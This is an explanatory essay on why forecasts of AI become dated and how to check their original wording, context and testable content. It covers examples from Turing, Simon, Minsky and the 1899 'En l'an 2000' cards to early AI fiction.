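# Why forecasts of AI age, and how to judge what they owe to their time

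## What it means for a forecast of AI to age

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about what machines will be able to do in the future. People made such statements in stories and drawings well before anyone had built a computer, and have since made them in lectures, research proposals, surveys and blog posts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, whether or not it names a year. Old forecasts often look dated because their makers had only the machines and worries of their own time to work with. This can happen quickly. Disney's EPCOT park opened in Florida in 1982 as a display of tomorrow's technology. In Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Seen the [retro]Future*, a writer who went there as a child in the early 1990s recalls that it already felt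 like the 1980s idea of the future.

"Dated" is a vague word, so it helps to divide a forecast into four parts: function, mechanism, setting and date. Suppose a magazine in 1978 predicts that by 1995 a computer holding ten thousand rules written by physicians will diagnose patients in country clinics that cannot find a doctor. Diagnosing patients is the function, or what the machine will do. The physicians' rules are the mechanism, or how it will do it. The country clinic without a doctor is part of the setting, which covers who will use the machine, for what purpose and in what kind of society, and the date is 1995.

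Each part of the forecast can become outdated while the others still hold. If no clinic has such a machine in 1995, the date was wrong. If a program does diagnose patients in 2020, but learned to do so from millions of medical records and contains no physician's rules, the forecast was right about the function but wrong about the mechanism. If the buyers are city hospitals trying to cut costs, and the country clinics have since found doctors, the setting was wrong too. Anyone who asks only whether the magazine was right has to decide which of these parts to count, usually without noticing.

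*Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) makes nearly the same division when scoring well-known stories against the AI that companies later built. Yu scores each story separately on how people create the AI, what it can do and how it reaches its users. The top-ranked work, Ted Chiang's 2010 novella about people who raise and sell digital companions, gets 6.8 out of 10 for creation, 4.7 for capabilities and 8.5 for deployment. These scores are one reader's judgment, and others might dispute them all, but a single score would have hidden how much better Chiang did on deployment than on capabilities.

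### Three ways of ageing

A forecast ages most visibly when its date passes. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts back to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the prediction alongside several others from the same talk. IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled it by beating the world champion in 1997, thirty years late. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of AI forecasts that missed, counts Simon's as a failure, which is fair about the date, though he was right about what a computer would be able to do.

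The mechanism in a forecast becomes obsolete when people get the predicted result by other means. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. It predicted that AI agents, programs that browse the web and work for long stretches on their own, would arrive in 2025, and they did. Kokotajlo expected developers to build them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, because game-playing programs had been a great success of the 2010s. Developers used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead, and Kokotajlo calls that part of the story "totally wrong" in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Outdated mechanisms are easier to spot in older forecasts, such as a French picture card of 1899 on which a hand crank grinds schoolbooks into sound. EDUCAUSE,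 an association for technology in higher education, published an essay that calls such details reverse anachronisms, meaning pieces of the forecaster's present that remain in the imagined future.

The concern behind a forecast can also fade. In 1944 Dorothy Roe, the women's editor of the Associated Press, wrote a poem promising Americans that "after the war" they would press a button for food, drink and clean dishes. Dishwashers did arrive, but the wartime longing for a reward has gone, and without it the poem reads as a list of appliances. A more recent case is Kokotajlo's 2021 story, in which AI propaganda plays a large part and splits American political camps into separate online worlds by 2026. Kokotajlo now thinks this prediction was mostly wrong, and suspects the mistake came from assuming that technology companies would keep moderating political speech as they did in 2021. That judgment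 is very uncertain, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results.

### Era influence and error

Era influence is how much of a forecast's content comes from the technology and concerns of its time. It is easy to mistake for error because the forecasts that people share as period pieces tend to be the ones that failed. A well-informed reader can judge era influence on the day of publication by comparing the forecast with the machines and worries of that year, but has to wait to judge whether the forecast was wrong. A forecast can show strong or weak era influence and can turn out right or wrong, and the table gives one case of each of the four combinations, classified by the technology the forecast rests on.

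| | Came true | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on the machines of its day | Kokotajlo, 2021: language models will become chatbots and then agents | Dartmouth proposal, 1955: ten researchers can make a significant advance towards machine intelligence in one summer |
| Owes little to the machines of its day | Claude Shannon, 1961: translation and pattern recognition may need a different type of computer | Mortimer Taube, 1961: a theorem of logic rules out machine intelligence |

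The top row is the most instructive because both forecasts used similar reasoning. The Dartmouth proposal was the plan for the 1956 conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its four organisers, Shannon among them, included people who had designed working computers. They were used to breaking hard problems into simple models, and they had seen machines do mathematics that normally required a skilled person. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an impartial observer in 1955 would have found the plan more reliable than any alternative, since nobody yet had reason to think that parsing an English sentence was harder than advanced calculation. Kokotajlo also started from existing technology and repeatedly asked what the obvious next step would be.

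Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind, where more labour and money will reach the goal, and insight, where someone must have a new idea first. This distinction may explain why the approach worked for Kokotajlo but failed for the Dartmouth group. Most of the steps in Kokotajlo's story were grind, such as bigger models, further training and longer runs. The Dartmouth group needed several insights, and they could not have known from experience how many.

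In the bottom row, Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel in 1961 that efficient machines for tasks like translation might be computers in which groups of components perform each function together and no single component has a simple job. This describes the neural networks that now translate text fairly well, but it fits their hardware less well, since each transistor in the chips they run on still does something simple. Taube, a librarian and an early critic of AI, argued against machine intelligence from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, and added that translation needs an intuition that computers cannot have. His choice of example owes something to the period, since translation was a fashionable research goal in 1961, but his argument would apply equally to computers of any decade. Muehlhauser objects that if the theorem does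 not prevent a brain from being intelligent, it is hard to see why it should prevent a machine from being so.

A forecast that once looked wrong can also come true later. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley's book *Giant Brains* envisioned machines that would serve as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. The roboticist Brooks (1988), in *AI: great expectations*, cited this as an unfulfilled hope. Republishing the column in 2025, Brooks conceded that the stenographer and the translator now exist, though the psychiatrist does not. This partial success does not change how much the forecast owed to its time, because the book reasoned from the speed at which the computers of the 1940s could multiply. Brooks still considers the forecast unwarranted, because Berkeley could not have known about the advances it would require. By Brooks's figures, the machines that now take dictation and translate are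 some hundred billion times faster than Berkeley's, and they also took more than fifty years of research.

### What "thinking machine" suggested, and when

To recognise a borrowed mechanism one needs a rough idea of what was there to borrow.

- 1700s to the 1910s, clockwork and steam. Clockmakers built mechanical figures that wrote and played music, and in the 1830s Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose calculating engine made of gears, for steam to drive. In March 1914 Scientific American was still praising a machine of over 15,000 parts as a brain "of brass" that could not make a mistake.
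- 1920s and 1930s, the robot as factory worker. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", for artificial workers that a company manufactures and sells.
- Late 1940s and 1950s, the electronic brain. ENIAC, a room-sized American computer, could multiply 500 pairs of ten-digit numbers in a second, and speed of that sort suggested thought.
- 1956 to the early 1970s, symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols such as words, logical formulas or chess positions. Some of the first researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand intelligence in general.
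- 1980s, expert systems, which hold the rules that human specialists follow in one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers and by 1986 was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated 40 million dollars a year.
- Early 1960s, late 1980s and again from about 2012, neural networks. These are webs of simple units that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. The machine that Bernard Widrow described at Stanford in 1962 had 102 weights, and Widrow planned a successor with 1,500; Brooks reckons that talking to a computer in English took more than a billion times as many.
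- From 2022, language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and from 2025, agents built on them. ChatGPT brought the first to a mass public in November 2022. For the second, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025.

The dates mark when each idea dominated public talk, and the periods overlap considerably. Neural networks appear three times. Surveying the field in 1963, Shannon described logical, rule-of-thumb and neural approaches as competing at the time, and expected nothing spectacular from the neural one for a decade or two. So the year of a forecast narrows down its likely mechanism but doesn't settle it. Someone writing in 1962 might have had either chess programs or Widrow's machine in mind.

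Pessimistic forecasts also reflect their time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that various things were impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser reads his argument as applying only to computers running the symbolic programs of the day, and on that reading much of it was right. In 2002, after expert systems had disappointed and before neural networks returned, Sue Curry Jansen published an essay titled "What Was Artificial Intelligence?" It seemed to her then that it might be wise to give up the founders' grander vision.

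### Why people dig up old forecasts

Forecasters of AI have little to learn from except old predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists a shortage of resolved forecasts, meaning ones whose outcome is known, among the field's main weaknesses. Without them, nobody can check whether a forecaster's confidence is deserved. People on opposite sides of current arguments about AI therefore rely heavily on old predictions.

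One use of failed forecasts is to dismiss new ones. *Russell's Teapot* (2026), an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), responds with "a strong sense of déjà vu" to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is imminent. It cites years of promises about driverless cars and humanoid robots, and a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that nearly 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The essay also argues that Silicon Valley's timelines follow the need to raise money. If that is why the old forecasts failed, it is a reason to doubt company chiefs with shares to sell, but hardly a reason to doubt academics who have no such interest. The essay separately argues that scaling up language models cannot produce intelligence, and that argument doesn't depend on anyone's track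 record.

Lists of failures can be used in the same way. Boys Who Cried AI had 34 entries in 2026, and all 20 that it treats as closed are misses. Such a list cannot give a failure rate, because nobody collected the successful forecasts. Boys Who Cried AI also includes a 1970 promise of human-level intelligence in "three to eight years" attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who vehemently denied having said it.

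Other writers cite old forecasts in support of new ones. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at everything by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author had helped with the scenario, opened with the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The post also acknowledged the story's misses, such as placing American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, when they came in 2022. Still, the argument works only if the story succeeded through skill that also applies to a harder question. Kokotajlo has said that getting the exact years right was partly luck.

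Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews a more recent period, the 18 months to October 2026, and finds that most forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054; in September 2026, Todd writes, AI seems to have solved one. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. This is evidence against explaining their forecasts as salesmanship, at least over this period. Whether forecasters should now predict earlier dates depends on why most forecasts were too slow. Todd's own were too slow because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and many of Todd's numbers were a compromise between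 the two possibilities.

A poor record can also be a reason not to commit to any forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites the "underwhelming track record" of AI forecasters as grounds for uncertainty about timelines in both directions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares two famous failed forecasts. A New York Times editorial of 1920 declared spaceflight impossible on the grounds that a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. Its writer knew Newton's laws but overlooked the propellant that a rocket throws out behind it. Elon Musk has said repeatedly since 2015 that full self-driving was a year or two away, overlooking all the things that can delay a technology. Anyone who uses either case against a forecast made in 2026 first has to show that the new forecaster has overlooked the same kind of thing.

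## Establishing what was forecast, by whom and for whom

Judging an old forecast starts with checking its original wording, because people who argue from old forecasts tend to copy them from one another. Muehlhauser often found that later versions differed from the originals. Copying may drop a word that tied the forecast to its time or that determines whether it came true.

1. Find the earliest source. If a history book quotes a talk, look for the talk.
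2. Fix the date on which the forecaster spoke or wrote, because "within ten years" runs from that day and not from a reprint.
3. Copy the whole claim, with the sentences around it and every "if", "unless" and "probably".
4. Note who heard or read it, and who paid for the work behind it.
5. Restate the claim so that events could prove it false, and keep the restatement next to the original words.

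Later paraphrases don't count as evidence of the original forecast, and neither do the author's own later explanations, since a forecaster looking back already knows what happened. A revised prediction is a new forecast with its own date. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, made several forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that could take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

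### Turning a text into a testable claim

Some forecasts need no restating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and anyone can check this once they have settled the rules of the test. Other forecasts contain a term that needs defining first, such as the "Omega point" that one author placed in 2040.

Philosophical arguments need the most work to turn into forecasts. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but not prove. This argument puts no limit on a machine's observable behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They treat Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance in the same way.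 Edmonds's argument predicts almost nothing, because it allows a machine that beats people in every situation people will ever meet.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that an author may reject the extracted claim, and they warn against exaggerating a forecast one dislikes or weakening one's own. Their rule is to take the most reasonable version that could prove false. This still leaves room for judgment. The restatement of Lucas's forecast is so much milder than the original that its coming true would hardly vindicate him.

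It also helps to know what kind of forecast one has. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish four types, and each fails in a different way.

| Type | Example | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | Within a decade of 2011, AIs will be replacing scientists | The date passes without it |
| Scenario | If someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, ordinary people will lose their jobs en masse | Someone builds it and the jobs remain |
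| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan | Someone carries out the plan and it doesn't work |
| Issue or metastatement | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge | Someone builds it without one |

The types overlap. The Dartmouth proposal was a plan with a timetable, and AI 2027 combines a scenario with a timeline, which made it easy to misreport.

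Their second list covers how forecasters reach their conclusions. A causal model works forward from known causes, as a physicist does with energy and momentum. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. With the outside view, a forecaster groups a case with others that seem similar and expects it to behave as they did. Kurzweil, for instance, noticed exponential curves across computing and expected AI to follow one too. Another method is philosophical argument, such as Lucas's case against AI. The last two are expert and non-expert judgement, and the non-experts include physicists and company chiefs from outside the field. In *How We're Predicting AI*, an earlier version of the scheme, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) called these two "authority", a plainer name for what the reader is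 relying on.

Most forecasts mix methods, but labeling them by method still helps readers find the influence of their era. Readers can examine what people could measure that year when a forecast extends a trend, and which machines the expert had worked with when it relies on an expert's judgment.

### Turing, 1950

According to the usual summary, Alan Turing predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2000. Armstrong and colleagues use this version as an example of a timeline, although their introduction gives a fuller one that includes a 30% pass rate.

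*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the parties correctly after five minutes of questioning.

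Interrogators would be right half the time by guessing, so Turing still expected them to identify the machine more often than not. He also set no pass mark. The 30% in later summaries, which people have since treated as one, was his estimate of how well machines would be doing by then.

The summary also omits the storage figure and, with it, most of Turing's reasoning. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes. Turing noted that estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, thought that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could fill the store in fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹) if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method,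 and suggested writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the forecast combines a rough causal model of the hardware with expert judgment about the programming.

In the same passage, Turing made a second forecast, that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. An essay in The New Atlantis turns this into a prediction about the general public. That version would have to be tested with a poll of the whole population, whereas testing Turing's own requires evidence of how educated people talked in 2000.

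The paper appeared in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda", to make philosophers and scientists take intelligent behaviour by computers seriously (quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper). Turing was therefore writing for people he hoped to win over, though that doesn't make the forecast insincere.

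A testable version of Turing's forecast might be that by about 2000, someone will have programmed a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage so that average interrogators misidentify it at least 30% of the time after five minutes. This goes further than Turing, who wrote that such programming would be "possible". The fact that nobody had done it by 2000 would not strictly refute him. The restatement also leaves open who the other hidden party is. Turing first describes the game with a man and a woman, then puts a machine in the man's place, and readers disagree about whether the machine has to pass for a woman or just for a person.

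### Simon and Newell, 1957

Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion was one of four in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a talk that the two wrote together. Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The forecast was for the next ten years, so it expired in November 1967. A recollection on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page dates the talk to 1956 and calls it Simon's inaugural address as the society's president, which would end the ten years a year too early.

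These are the four predictions, each for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules keep it out.
2. A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

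Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk but carelessly ends the fourth prediction at the words "qualitative statements". That version could hardly have failed, since a great many psychological theories were already qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording and report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk.

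The predictions also differ in how clearly they can fail. The chess prediction leaves the least room for argument, because chess has a recognised champion, and anyone who quotes it alone leaves out the ones that are harder to judge. The second depends on someone deciding what counts as "important", and Simon didn't say who. For the third, he named critics as the judges but didn't say how many of them must agree. The fourth would require somebody to count theories.

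Simon told the audience what evidence he based his predictions on. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems, and they were also using it to predict how people solve such problems. Several computers could play rudimentary chess. ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music that "a competent judge" had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Each of the four predictions thus extends something a program had already begun to do in 1957. Simon also warned that successful examples were "still very few", a caveat that people rarely include when they repeat the predictions.

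Simon's listeners applied mathematics to management. He told them their methods suited well-structured problems such as factory scheduling but could not handle most executive decisions, such as how to word a sick-leave policy. He said heuristic programs, which search by rules of thumb, would change that, and the paper's subtitle calls them the next advance in operations research. So Simon was promoting his own line of work to people who might take it up. Newell was affiliated with both the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which jointly produced the theorem-proving program.

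The talk also contains the famous prediction that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser thinks it sounds like an expectation of a few decades, given the predictions around it, but it has no date and so does not count as a fifth ten-year prediction.

### The "three to eight years" attributed to Minsky

The earliest source for this quotation is *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), in the 20 November issue of Life (1970). The article profiled a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, whose builders spelled its name Shakey. According to Darrach, Marvin Minsky had recently said, "with quiet certitude", that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius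 within months of starting to educate itself. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked found the timetable a little wishful, and a common answer was "give us 15 years".

There are good reasons to doubt that Minsky said it. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, whose histories of AI Muehlhauser cites, both report that Minsky denied the quotation in writing after the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped build Shakey, told McCorduck that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context, and that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers at the time. Yet the article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor after the robot and watching it push a ramp into place. Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and writes that Shakey could explore the moon for months,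 though Crevier says it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

A detail in Darrach's own article also supports this. That autumn Minsky and Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and Papert remarked that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. At that stage, hoping for a machine that could play office politics by 1978 would have taken unusual confidence.

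On the other side, the denials come from people the article had embarrassed, and Muehlhauser could not find Minsky's letter to check exactly what it disputed. Minsky also had a reputation for saying outrageous things. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls a former associate's advice before an interview in 1993: "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." Minsky's published forecasts were optimistic too, though in 1967 he wrote of "a generation", which is much longer than eight years. His later claim to have thought in 1970 that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years does not help settle the question, because the earliest trace of it that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981.

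The evidence casts doubt on the quotation but does not settle whether it is accurate. A writer can safely say that Darrach reported it in 1970, which makes it good evidence of what *Life* told its readers about AI that year. The sentence Minsky published in 1967 is a much better source for his own expectations.

### Collections of failed predictions

*Boys Who Cried AI*, also titled *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), has no category for forecasts that came true. It quotes only one of Simon and Newell's four predictions, the one about chess. Its entry for Minsky's "three to eight years" presents the quotation as fact, without mentioning the denial. *This week in The History of AI*, on another website, also repeats the quotation and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

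Quotations also lose words as they are copied. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The archive drops the clause about compartments without marking the omission. That clause is the easier one to test, since one can at least try to list compartments of intellect. American Heritage had made the same cut 25 years earlier, in 2001, which suggests that the short version has been copied from one source to another. The magazine also quotes Minsky as adding that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". In Darrach's article, the remark about pets has no date and is conditional on computers taking control, in which case they might keep us as pets if we were lucky.

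Simon's best-known sentence has been misdated and quoted out of context. He wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do, so his deadline was 1980. The archive and American Heritage both give 1985, probably because Simon reprinted the essay in 1965. Muehlhauser points out that the next sentence in the original says people will keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and people could keep one even if machines could do everything. The context changes Simon's prediction about employment more than his prediction about machines.

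Some of the statements the archive scores as predictions were goals or statements of odds. Mark Zuckerberg's, from 2016, begins "One of our goals", and a company can miss a goal without having forecast anything. In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and a single outcome cannot falsify a statement of odds. Other entries are scored on a different question from the one the forecaster raised. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The archive counts this as wrong because the number of radiologists has grown, but that growth doesn't show whether radiologists or deep learning systems read scans more accurately.

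The archive is still useful as an index. Its entries for Minsky and for Simon and Newell cite the book, journal or magazine that the words came from. The chess entry also keeps the condition about the rules and mentions that the paper contained four predictions.

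## Drawings and stories: separating the imagined task from the borrowed machine

A drawing or a story rarely states its forecast in a sentence that someone can test. The maker shows a machine at work, and the viewer, who has to put the forecast into words, can easily add things that didn't exist at the time. One way to avoid this is to list the function, the mechanism and the setting separately, in terms that people at the time would have understood, and then mark every item that already existed when the work appeared. The unmarked items are the maker's own contribution. The marked items may show the influence of the era, but they don't prove it, because an artist can have good reasons for drawing a familiar thing while knowing that it will disappear.

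### The French cards of the year 2000

*En l'an 2000* ("In the year 2000") is a series of small colour prints that French artists made between 1899 and 1910. The scenes include flying firemen, underwater croquet and a bus towed by a whale. The Public Domain Review's *Lost Futures* gives the usual history. Armand Gervais, a Lyon toymaker, commissioned the cards for the Paris world exhibition of 1900, and a commercial artist named Jean-Marc Côté drew the first fifty. Gervais died while they were in production. The cards stayed in his closed factory for about 25 years and then with an antiquarian for another fifty. The Canadian writer Christopher Hyde found them in a Paris shop and lent them to Isaac Asimov, who published them in 1986 in the book *Futuredays*.

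Other accounts contradict nearly every part of this. The Public Domain Review counts at least 78 cards, and Scroll.in's *Postcards from the future* counts at least 87. Records at Mucem, a museum in Marseille, such as *à compartiments (3x3), EN L'AN 2000*, list 74 captions on eight printed sheets. Gizmodo's *Jean-Marc Côté's Visions of the Year 2000 (1899)* notes that *Futuredays* names a toy firm as the sponsor in some places and a cigarette firm in others. The French national library has credited the pictures to an artist called Villemard and dated them to 1910. Its description, which Boing Boing's *French art from 1910* (2007) translates, describes them as labels that probably came with food.

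The accounts also differ on whether the public saw the cards. Hyde says they never reached the public, in a note reprinted in Cyberneticzoo's *1899*. Scroll.in says they circulated widely at the Paris exhibition, which it dates a year early, to 1899. Halliburton says in *Visions of the Year 2000* that they were displayed at the exhibition.

The date matters more for some cards than for others. One shows a couple in a drawing room with radium in the fireplace. In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde first measured the heat that radium gives off, so that card is hard to date to 1899. The school scene is dated 1899 in Asimov's book and 1910 in the library's collection. Everything borrowed in it was familiar by 1899, so we can read it the same way with either date.

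### Books into a machine

The school card shows pupils at long desks, wearing headsets on wires that hang from above. A large machine to one side has a tray for books and a hand crank. Viewers disagree about what travels down the wires. The caption in Old Photo Gallery's *#11 Machine that automatically convert textbooks into audio* describes it as sound. Kirkus Reviews' *Futuredays*, a notice of Asimov's book from 1986, describes the pupils as learning through electrical impulses, and a Russian description on Wikimedia Commons' *File:France in XXI Century. School.jpg* describes the machine as pumping knowledge straight into their brains. The Mucem record lists a schoolmaster, a pupil and an unusual apparatus with books, and the picture itself establishes little more.

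The card can be read as two different forecasts. In the first, a machine reads printed books aloud to a class. The headsets and the recorded voice were not new, since by 1899 the phonograph was 22 years old and Parisians could already listen to the opera through telephone receivers. The new part was a machine that turned print into speech without a human reader, which Ray Kurzweil demonstrated in 1976, well before 2000. In the second forecast, a machine lets pupils learn without study, and no machine does that yet. Without evidence of what the artist meant, a careful reader would record both forecasts and count the card as neither a hit nor a miss.

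The crank shows the borrowed mechanism most clearly. The machine takes in books as a mill takes in grain, and somebody has to turn it by hand although the room is full of electrical wiring. The setting is also borrowed, with its one schoolmaster, rows of desks and printed textbooks. The device doesn't require a classroom, since pupils could wear the headsets at home. But most children in 2000 still went to a school and sat in front of a teacher, so copying the schools of its time was a good guess for this part of the card.

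### The maid and the electric polisher

It was a worse guess for the card called "Un Frotteur électrique". A *frotteur* was a servant who polished wooden floors, so the caption gives the machine a servant's job title. The Mucem record describes a maid and a household machine in a wealthy interior, and the maid is guiding the machine across the floor.

Open Culture's *How French Artists in 1899 Envisioned What Life Would Look Like* remarks that the invention is "now called a Roomba", which gives the artist too much credit. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2002, finds its own way around the furniture, whereas the maid on the card steers the machine and it only does the rubbing. Electric motors and brushes already existed, and the artist combined them for housework. The artist therefore forecast a powered appliance and left the steering, the part of the work that would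 need AI, to the maid.

She also dates the picture. Macmillan's *Imagining the Future of Technology*, from a history textbook, asks students how far gender roles in the cards change along with the machines. In this card they don't change at all, and one household still pays a woman to clean its floor. In another card, a servant waits on diners whose food comes from a chemist. In the comments on Language Log's *Past Futures* (2024), a linguist's post about the cards, one reader argues that the disappearance of servants was a bigger change than the technology, and completely unexpected.

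Another reader there defends the artists, arguing that when nobody knows which way something will change, it can be sensible to assume it will stay the same. The reader who brought up the servants replies that this doesn't excuse dressing people in the year 2000 in the clothes of 1900, because fashion was certain to change. The artists could imagine social change when it followed directly from a machine. One card shows people gathered in a circus tent to look at a horse. Predicting the loss of the maid took more steps, because the artists would have had to foresee factory and office jobs drawing women out of domestic service.

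Captions need to be read as carefully as the drawings. One card shows a man talking to a woman's projected image in what looks much like a video call. The Language Log post concludes from the wax cylinders and foot pedals that the two are exchanging recordings, much as people might mail each other DVDs. But the caption in the Mucem record reads "Correspondance Cinéma-Phono-Télégraphique", and "Télégraphique" suggests that something was sent by wire. The card may be closer to a video call than the post concludes, though the caption doesn't show that the conversation was live.

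### Stories from the steam engine to HAL

Fiction gives us more to work with than a card, because characters explain their machines. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper The Press. Butler traced machinery from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and observed that it had developed far faster than any animal. He wrote that people were also giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that people were creating their own successors.

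The engines existed in 1863, and so did machines that made other machines. Butler added the idea that machines would succeed people as rulers. But in his letter people still feed the machines, repair them and bury the dead ones, much as stokers and mechanics looked after engines in his day. He also noticed that watches had developed from much bulkier clocks, and suggested that machines often shrink as they improve, which turned out to be true of computers.

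Butler's opinion of this future changed much faster than the machinery did. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter from Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's book on self-reproducing machines, follows his later writings. In 1865 he described machines as extra limbs that improve the people who use them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), they are parasites that live off people's love of comfort, and human bodies may waste away as a result. Butler reached three conclusions in nine years from the same engines and the same theory of evolution, so the period cannot have determined any of them.

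Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a learning machine to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Its brain is a set of wheels. When two wheels happen to turn together, the machine links them with a loose band, which tightens each time they turn together again, until one wheel can drive the other. A second layer of machinery lets it think through future events. It helps to separate the mechanism's materials from its principle. Any Victorian mill had wheels and bands. The principle that parts become more strongly linked when they are active together has lasted much better. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule for brain cells in 1949, and some early neural networks used it. Marshall's principle did not depend on the wheels, though it too had a source in the period, since he drew on recent psychology.

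In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons summon food, music and clothing. A "mending apparatus" keeps the worldwide Machine in order until the apparatus itself breaks down. Modern readers often say that Forster predicted the internet, and that is fair as a description of the function, since his characters seldom meet and get everything through a network. But the equipment is Edwardian, with electric switches, a lift and a tubular railway. Forster also imagined a society in which nobody could manage without the system or repair it.

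In *R.U.R. Rossum's Universal Robots*, Čapek borrowed less from the machines of 1920 than from the way factories made them. His robots are living creatures that workers assemble from a biochemical material made by a secret formula. The factory's director compares making them to making petrol engines, since neither should have features that the job doesn't require. In the opening stage directions of an English version, *R. U. R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, one office wall has shipping and railway maps and another has an advertisement for the cheapest labour. So the play is set in an industrial company of its time, but its robots are meant to do any work a person can, a much broader function than the machines of 1920 could have suggested.

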